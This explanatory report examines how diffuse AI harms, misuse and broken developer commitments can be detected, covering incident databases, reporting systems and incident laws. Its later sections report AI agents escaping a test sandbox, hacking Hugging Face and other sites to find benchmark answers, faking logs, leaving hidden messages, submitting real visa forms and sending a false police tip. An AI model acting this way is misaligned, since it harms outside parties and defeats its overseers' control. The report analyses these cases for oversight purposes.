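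Bias in the data can cause more false alarms than repeated testing does. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, examined health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe, and checked the records monthly for signs that it did. One common method, which compares vaccinated people with patients from the year before, raised false alarms for 28 per cent of the conditions, against a target of 5 per cent. Correcting for the repeated checks reduced this only to 18.3 per cent. Correcting for bias as well, using the false alarms to estimate its size, reduced it to 5.4 per cent.

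The administrator of an AI reporting system could borrow this technique. If reports of harm from a chatbot rose by half after an update, she could also count complaints about something the update can't have affected, such as billing. If those rose by half too, people had probably just become more willing to complain.

### Why incident databases do less

Most public records of AI failures are incident databases, which collect cases from the news. By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218, as well as 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. These are useful collections of examples, but they cover every kind of AI system and contain few reports about any one system.

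*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a database. In one example, a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people from certain postcodes.

1. Detection: somebody has to notice the harm, but each applicant sees only her own refusal.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, although the bank may never have mentioned a model.
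3. Recording: somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive after the bank replaces the model.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person willing to report it, and the bank has little reason to publish it.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report, which may appear only in a local newspaper.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident, which is difficult for a pattern with no single date or victim.

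Small differences at each stage multiply. If a dramatic accident has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, it has a 53 per cent chance of passing all six (0.9⁶). If a diffuse harm has a 50 per cent chance at each stage, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of passing all six (0.5⁶). The database would then contain 34 times as many accidents as diffuse harms, even if the two were equally common.

The way each database finds its cases adds further distortions. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent. Most of them submit articles they happen to come across, so the count depends heavily on what a small group of people read. The OECD's software groups news articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit that journalists cover for months can become several incidents.

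People who run the AI Incident Database reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added a case that illustrates the kind of incident it includes. An AI scribe had falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms, and a national broadcaster reported her story. The entry is good evidence that the scribe can make this mistake, but not of how often it does. A hospital that collects its own clinicians' comments would be better placed to find out.

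Researchers at MIT use software to rate how severe each incident in the database is, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as job losses. If a pricing algorithm overcharged a million people by a dollar each, every overcharge would be rated "negligible" even though the total loss was a million dollars.

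### Counting harm without exposure

Even a complete list of reports would not show whether an AI system was becoming more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × rate of harm × reporting rate.

Exposure is the number of people who could have been harmed, or of interactions that could have caused harm. The reporting rate is the share of people harmed who report it. If reports triple, the system may be three times as dangerous, it may have three times as many users, or the people it harms may be three times as likely to report.

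*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate these effects in a case study of chatbots and self-harm. It examines how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's database had eight and 77, but only one and three after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. On any of these counts, the danger seems to have grown at least threefold.

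The researchers then estimated exposure. They calculated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share of bad replies: 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. This gave the following totals:

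| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate of harm | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by two-thirds, but the rate fell by almost half. The lower rate suggests that the safeguards improved, but because the total rose, more people probably needed help after a bad reply.

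The totals are very rough. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so ordinary ones may have gone better, and other companies' chatbots may have behaved differently. The researchers ran simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. In about 59 per cent of the simulations, exposure rose while the rate of harm fell. The rate of harm rose in 10 per cent, and the trend was too unclear to classify in the other 32 per cent.

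The estimate also depends almost entirely on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. Developers disclose little about how people use their models and with what effects. They scored an average of 15 per cent in this area on a 2024 transparency index (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). An administrator also can't run the over-representation test without knowing μ₀, each group's share of users. American mortgage lenders have to publish data on their applicants, but an outsider testing a chatbot would have to ask the developer for this information or survey the public.

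### False and coordinated reports

Anyone can file a report, including people who have never used the system. Campaigners already flood websites with bad reviews of products they dislike, and they could do the same to an AI company. Suppose the group with 20 per cent of the loan applicants files 200 of 1,000 genuine reports, in line with its share. About 231 fake reports in the group's name would raise its share of reports to the 35 per cent threshold. For a group with 2 per cent of the applicants and 20 reports, 16 fakes would reach the equivalent threshold of 3.5 per cent. The betting test would need more fakes than this to raise an alarm, but small groups are clearly easier to impersonate.

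A dishonest lender could also use fake reports to hide discrimination. If the group it discriminated against filed 400 of 1,000 genuine reports, adding 143 fake reports attributed to other applicants would lower the group's share from 40 to 35 per cent.

Honest reports can also mislead. If a popular video urges viewers to complain, one person's opinion may produce hundreds of reports, which the basic version of the test treats as independent evidence. Dai and colleagues note that other versions can relax this assumption, but the administrator still has to notice that the reports are connected.

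Checking a random sample of reports would catch crude fraud. In the first example, the group's reports would include 231 fakes and 200 genuine ones, so a random check of 100 would find about 54 fakes. To make such checks possible, the administrator could ask for an application number or a chat transcript. But each requirement will put some people off, especially if the transcript is about their mental health. A support group that its members trust may hear from people who would never fill in an official form.

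An administrator could also encourage people to take part by paying for reports that prove correct. But payment would give people a reason to exaggerate, a problem performing rights societies have when musicians report their own concerts. Most people who report a chatbot's mistakes gain nothing from it, which makes their reports more believable but probably also less common.

### Lessons from vaccines and aviation

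Many risks of general-purpose AI depend on how people use it and may appear only after its release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) therefore recommends a reporting system like those in healthcare and transport. Those systems have had decades to deal with reluctant reporters and unreliable reports.

VAERS takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. VAERS can still be useful because officials treat an unusual pattern as a reason to investigate, and other studies can then measure the risk. A reporting system for AI harms that only listed suspicious patterns, with nobody to follow them up, would be much less valuable.

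People who report aviation safety problems may reveal their own mistakes, so NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines. Some aviation schemes also offer limited immunity from enforcement to people who report problems voluntarily. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to apply these principles to the EU's rules on AI incidents by separating reports from legal liability and creating independent investigators.

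Immunity for people who report would suit an engineer who released a faulty model, or a doctor who missed an error in an AI scribe's notes. A user harmed by a chatbot needs privacy rather than immunity, and some reason to believe that reporting will make a difference.

Separating reports from liability also conflicts with the way performing rights societies work, since they collect evidence to make music users pay. If nobody could use AI incident reports in court, developers might report more, but the people harmed would lose evidence. One compromise would protect the person who files a report but still allow claims against the company based on other evidence.

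Bommasani and colleagues think that reporting systems work best for risks that both regulators and industry want to reduce. Airlines lose passengers when planes crash, so they have good reason to share what they learn. An AI developer may earn more from a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking, and has less reason to look for the harm this causes. For such harms, confidentiality is unlikely to be enough, and a reporting system would need either a legal duty on developers to report or reports directly from the public.

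Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a short, precise list of harms, because systems with very broad criteria have sometimes collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. A short list suits developers, who need to know exactly what the law requires of them, but it could keep users from reporting harms that the list omits. A form designed in early 2025 might well have omitted excessive flattery, since OpenAI had no test for it. Users should be able to describe a problem in their own words, and software could then group similar descriptions for a person to review.

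## Detecting misuse spread across several AI companies

A woman who loses her savings to an online fraud can report the messages she received, but she usually can't tell whether an AI system wrote them, let alone which company's. A fraudster could write his messages with one company's chatbot, make a profile picture with another's image generator and translate the messages with a third's model. Each company would have a record of his requests, but he might look like an ordinary customer in each one.

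In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators.

The companies have to pool what they know to detect this misuse. The victims haven't seen the companies' records, so they can't detect it by comparing screens, as the Instacart shoppers did.

A simple calculation shows how much they could gain. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is a criminal, and that a certain warning sign appears in half of criminals' accounts and 1 per cent of honest ones. Each sighting of the sign multiplies the odds that a customer is a criminal by 50. If n companies see it in accounts belonging to the same person, and the sightings are independent, the odds become

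50ⁿ to 9,999.

| Companies that see the sign | Chance that the customer is a criminal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

A company that banned everyone who showed the warning sign would be wrong about 199 times in 200. If three companies each saw the sign in the same person, they could together be fairly confident of misuse, provided their sightings were independent. They may not be. A security researcher may look suspicious to every company because she tests software for a living, and three warnings about her are little more evidence than one.

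### From one company's finding to another's

A sharing scheme has five steps.

1. A company finds abuse. Its software flags an account, and an investigator confirms that the customer is running a fraud.
2. The company reduces what it found to a signal, which should contain just enough for others to recognise the same person or material. It could be an email address, a file's digital fingerprint or a description of a pattern of behaviour.
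3. The company sends the signal to the others, either directly or through an intermediary that can conceal where it came from.
4. The others compare the signal with their own records.
5. If a company finds a match, it reviews the account and decides whether to close it, warn the victims or tell the police. It should also tell the sender whether the signal was right, or the sender will never learn of its mistakes.

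Each type of signal has a weakness. An email address identifies an account precisely, but a criminal can get a new one in minutes. A pattern of behavior is harder to change, but honest customers may fit it too. A file's fingerprint helps only if the same file turns up again.

### Fingerprints of child abuse images

The best-known schemes of this kind deal with images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, when they find them, but does not require them to search for them. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keep lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that analysts have checked. The Foundation's list has more than two million hashes. Companies compare new uploads with these lists, so they can recognise an illegal image without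 keeping a copy of it.

An image's cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the image. The software reports a match if two hashes are close enough. Allowing a larger difference between hashes catches more edited copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures.

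Even with a very low error rate, a large share of matches can be wrong if illegal images are rare. If a company checks a billion images a day and wrongly matches one in 100 million, it will get ten false matches a day. Those ten are about 1 per cent of its matches if it also finds 1,000 illegal images, but half of them if it finds only ten.

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell by 43 per cent partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral image, so the drop does not show that abuse fell by the same amount. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents.

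A list of known images can't identify a new image until somebody finds it and adds it to the list. AI has made new images much easier to produce. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

This method suits fraud even less. A chatbot can word every message differently, so there may be no repeated file to fingerprint. An image of child abuse is illegal wherever it appears, but a polite reminder to pay an invoice is a crime only if the invoice is false, and the AI company can't tell that from the text.

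### Cyber-threat sharing centres

Companies that share information about hackers face a problem closer to that of AI companies. Since 1998, the American government has encouraged each major industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The finance ISAC has about 5,000 member firms. When a bank finds a web address that hackers are using to steal passwords, it can send the address to the centre, which passes it to the other members so they can block it.

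These signals go out of date quickly, whereas the hash of an illegal image stays useful for as long as people circulate the image. If hackers abandon each web address after three days and sharing it takes two days, the other banks get one day's protection. The centres and the government have therefore tried to automate the exchange.

Sharing can also depend on very few contributors. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a free automated system for exchanging such signals. In 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that the number of signals shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. An exchange among six AI companies would be at least as vulnerable to the loss of one contributor.

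### What AI companies share

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security.

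The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement does not list fraud. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the people who could use it. Its original announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as the main targets. The agreement clearly covers a hacker who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but probably not a fraudster who pays for an account and asks for ordinary letters, even though losses from this kind of fraud are the most thinly spread across victims.

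Another gap is that some AI providers are not members of the Forum. If six of ten providers were members and a criminal chose two of the ten at random, both would be members only a third of the time. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other leading developers.

The companies have cooperated against a threat to their own business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Catching a copier protects a developer's own revenue, whereas catching a fraudster loses it a paying customer and mostly benefits people outside the company.

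Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that exchanging collections of techniques for defeating safeguards helped members improve their security. It does not disclose how many signals they shared, how many led to a match or how many were wrong. The Forum has good reason to keep the techniques secret, but it could publish those totals without helping an attacker.

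Companies also publish reports of misuse they have stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025. Other companies can use these reports to look for the same people in their own records, and the Forum has helped by putting researchers at different companies in touch. But each company chooses which cases to publish, usually after it has closed the accounts involved, so the reports can't show how much misuse it missed.

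Anthropic reported one of the most serious cases of misuse in November 2025. Hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations, with people only supervising. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic discovered the attack through its own monitoring, and argues that AI companies and the government therefore need to share information. If the hackers had divided the work between Claude and other models, Anthropic would have seen fewer signs of the attack.

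### The proposed AI sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it assigned the work to DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Seven months later, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's IT-ISAC, had already argued for using existing centres.

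Existing centres have staff, members and years of practice, and many attacks that use AI still involve familiar signals such as web addresses. The centres would be less suited to comparing AI customers' accounts, because most of their members have no such accounts.

In July 2026, the US government set up a group that brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services. Its members share information about software flaws that AI models have discovered, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This can help a hospital repair its systems before hackers get in, but an AI company wouldn't learn from it that another had just banned a customer they share.

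Several other plans have followed. An alliance linked to the chipmaker Nvidia announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). On 12 November, a White House task force on AI discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but it adopted no rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). With so many separate channels, a company may not know where to send a signal, and parts of the same case could end up in different places.

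### Wrong matches, privacy and private models

A mistaken flag does more damage when companies share it. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The software had assessed new photographs rather than matching them to a list. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022. If other companies had automatically acted on Google's finding, he could have lost his accounts with them too.

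Companies can reduce this risk by treating a signal as a reason to examine their own evidence. They also need to record where each suspicion came from. If company B flags a customer only because company A did, and company C treats the two flags as independent, C will estimate the chance of a crime at 20 per cent when the evidence supports only 0.5 per cent.

Replacing personal details with hashes protects privacy less than it seems to. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that can hash a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds and find the number behind any hash. Cryptographers have developed better methods that let two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Patterns of behaviour are harder to protect this way, because another company may need to see parts of a conversation to understand them.

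Sharing records cannot help companies detect misuse that none of them has recorded. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. Better detection by the large companies would push some criminals towards these models. That might still be worthwhile if the models were weaker or harder to use, but a fall in the number of matches could then mean that misuse had moved rather than declined.

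### Legal protection for sharing

Competitors who exchange information about their customers also take a legal risk. If four AI companies agreed to refuse the same person, a court might treat that as a boycott. Narrow sharing about criminals would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, which, according to Lawfare, courts apply to most agreements between competitors, but companies' lawyers may want more certainty. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. In 2026, the Justice Department acknowledged that this had left businesses without guidance, and it and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on what new guidance should cover, including data sharing.

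The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection, but only for sharing signs of a cyber threat. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share these signs with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law fits hacking much better than fraud, since a person can commit fraud with a persuasive letter and never break into a computer.

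The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new organisations from starting. He also thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need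 to share, but that Congress should update them to include distillation.

A bill sponsored by Senator Jim Banks and others, introduced in July 2026, would create an antitrust exemption specifically for AI companies, letting them share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith while keeping price-fixing illegal (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a similar exemption in the annual defence bill.

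In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment on the same subject that would offer only limited protection. Its exemption is an "affirmative defense", so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose. The exemption also doesn't cover boycotts, so companies relying on it would be safer sharing the evidence and then deciding separately whether to ban the customer. The July bill covers only defined national security risks, so companies sharing information about an ordinary fraudster would probably still have to rely on general antitrust law.

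## Checking whether AI developers keep their commitments

A developer commitment is a promise about safety or conduct that an AI company makes voluntarily or publishes because a law requires it. Breaking one can cause a diffuse harm, because it may slightly raise a risk that everyone shares without injuring anyone in particular.

Outsiders can catch some broken commitments more easily than others. If a company promised to publish a safety plan, anyone can look for the plan on its website. If it promised to test a model before release, only its staff and any evaluators it hired know what the tests involved. If it promised to keep its systems secure, or to limit how its own engineers use a model, almost nobody outside the company can check. The public learned of several security failures at leading developers in 2026, often because AI agents had escaped from a test and got onto other people's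 computers.

### Scoring companies on their promises

The Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. Its latest index, from July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If a promise is in a published policy, anyone can check such a finding by comparing the old and new versions.

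Scores mean less when no public evidence shows whether a company kept a promise. Suppose two companies each make ten promises, and a scorer gives a point for each one that public evidence shows the company kept. The first company keeps all ten but publishes evidence for only five. The second keeps five, publishes evidence for those, and secretly breaks the rest. Both score 50 per cent, or 100 per cent if the scorer ignores promises without evidence. With either method, the scorer cannot distinguish a secretive company from a dishonest one, and rewards companies for promising only what is easy to prove.

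### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that had just become legally binding. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, had taken effect that January. It requires major developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their frameworks and not mislead people about whether they do. Because each company writes its own framework, the law mostly requires companies to do what they said they would.

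The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

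OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, as the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex had explained. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that this model could not. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

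The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The second point is its strongest, because outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from an excuse when a company interprets a promise narrowly in the same document that reports on the product.

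The Midas Project could make its complaint without inside information, by comparing what OpenAI had published and said. Settling the complaint would require someone to examine OpenAI's tests and decide how independently the model could work. California's attorney general enforces the law, and a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Unlike ASCAP, which can sue a bar itself, the Midas Project can only give its evidence to an official and wait for him to act.

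### What the incident laws require

Other rules require developers to report certain failures. The main ones for the most powerful models are:

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Must they tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
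| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents | The state | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that resembles New York's and also takes effect in 2027. The EU separately requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to send reports to national authorities. EU officials don't have to combine or publish the two sets of reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

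The American definition of an incident is narrow. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met it by the end of November 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

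The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

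Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether California's law covered the breach. Three of its four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and did not apply. The fourth requires three things:

- The model used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
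- The episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish. The test was meant to provoke hacking, but not deception or an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets the second condition. The third condition is the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

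On 10 August, an official from the emergency services office told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report an incident only if it shows a higher risk of catastrophe, but officials may need the report to find out whether it does. When a report is required, it need contain little more than a date and a short summary.

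OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is informative about the agents, but it can't show whether OpenAI kept its security promises.

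OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits the EU's definition of a serious incident, while Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it does, but that future incidents may not. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. A vague duty may have an advantage, because a company that is unsure whether it must report may do so to be safe.

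In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill than SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. SB 53 was Wiener's compromise, and lawmakers narrowed it before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

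California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may make more progress through the investigation he has opened into the breach and a binding agreement he signed with OpenAI in 2025 about its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

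### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

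The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. An official who saw one would have had little reason to suspect an AI, since people also leave forms unfinished.

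Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Nobody was injured in either episode, so the state laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report them. Anthropic did not name some of the agencies involved because some affected parties had asked it not to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

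### The agents on Epoch AI's website

In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff. The agents did not gain access to private data.

The agents were taking part in a test by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, explains that Trajectory gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist. They also tried an SQL injection, which means entering database commands in the hope that the website will run them. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they realised it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

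On the same day that Epoch published its account, Trajectory published a detailed account of its own mistakes, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. No law required either account. Neely thinks Trajectory was so open because it knew Epoch would publish. That is plausible, but the same pressure works only if the victim notices the attack, learns who was responsible and is willing to discuss it publicly. Officials who received an unfinished visa form were much less likely to do any of this than AI researchers.

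### How outsiders find out

Developers have by far the best evidence, because they hold the transcripts of what their models did. But a company can miss incidents even when it wants to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts after the Hugging Face breach and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. That scan had left out some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

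Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as serious. In late September, it found the incidents involving government websites, which it considered less severe.

A company also decides when to disclose an incident. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

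Organisations that AI agents have attacked can report the attack without the developer's permission, but they may not notice it until they look for it. After other incidents became public, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites and found unauthorised edits and other activity by OpenAI agents, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Researchers have found other cases in public records. In August, a group discovered that agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange information. Reuters reported this on 4 September, citing the researchers and two unnamed sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover, and Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the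 open web* (2026) that the company should have reported it immediately.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a service that scans web addresses. About 30,000 of the scans may have come from AI agents. Some agents had used the service to get round limits on their internet access, and had tried to hack three public data providers. The activity went back to at least 6 March, more than two months before agents began using the German wiki or attacked Hugging Face. According to the paper's timeline, agents stopped using the German wiki on 22 June, four days before the period that METR and Redwood were allowed to examine.

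Disclosures from several companies can reveal a pattern that a single disclosure would not. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each reported an incident involving the testing contractor Irregular, according to The Record. Together, these reports gave every customer of Irregular a reason to check its tests, whereas any one of them could have looked like an isolated mistake.

Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence on whether developers keep promises about security and internal use, because breaking those promises may never affect a system outside the company. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations, and lets those who successfully sue over a breach of these protections recover legal fees. This reduces the financial risk of speaking up, but employees still risk their careers in an industry with few large employers, and they can report only what they have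 seen.

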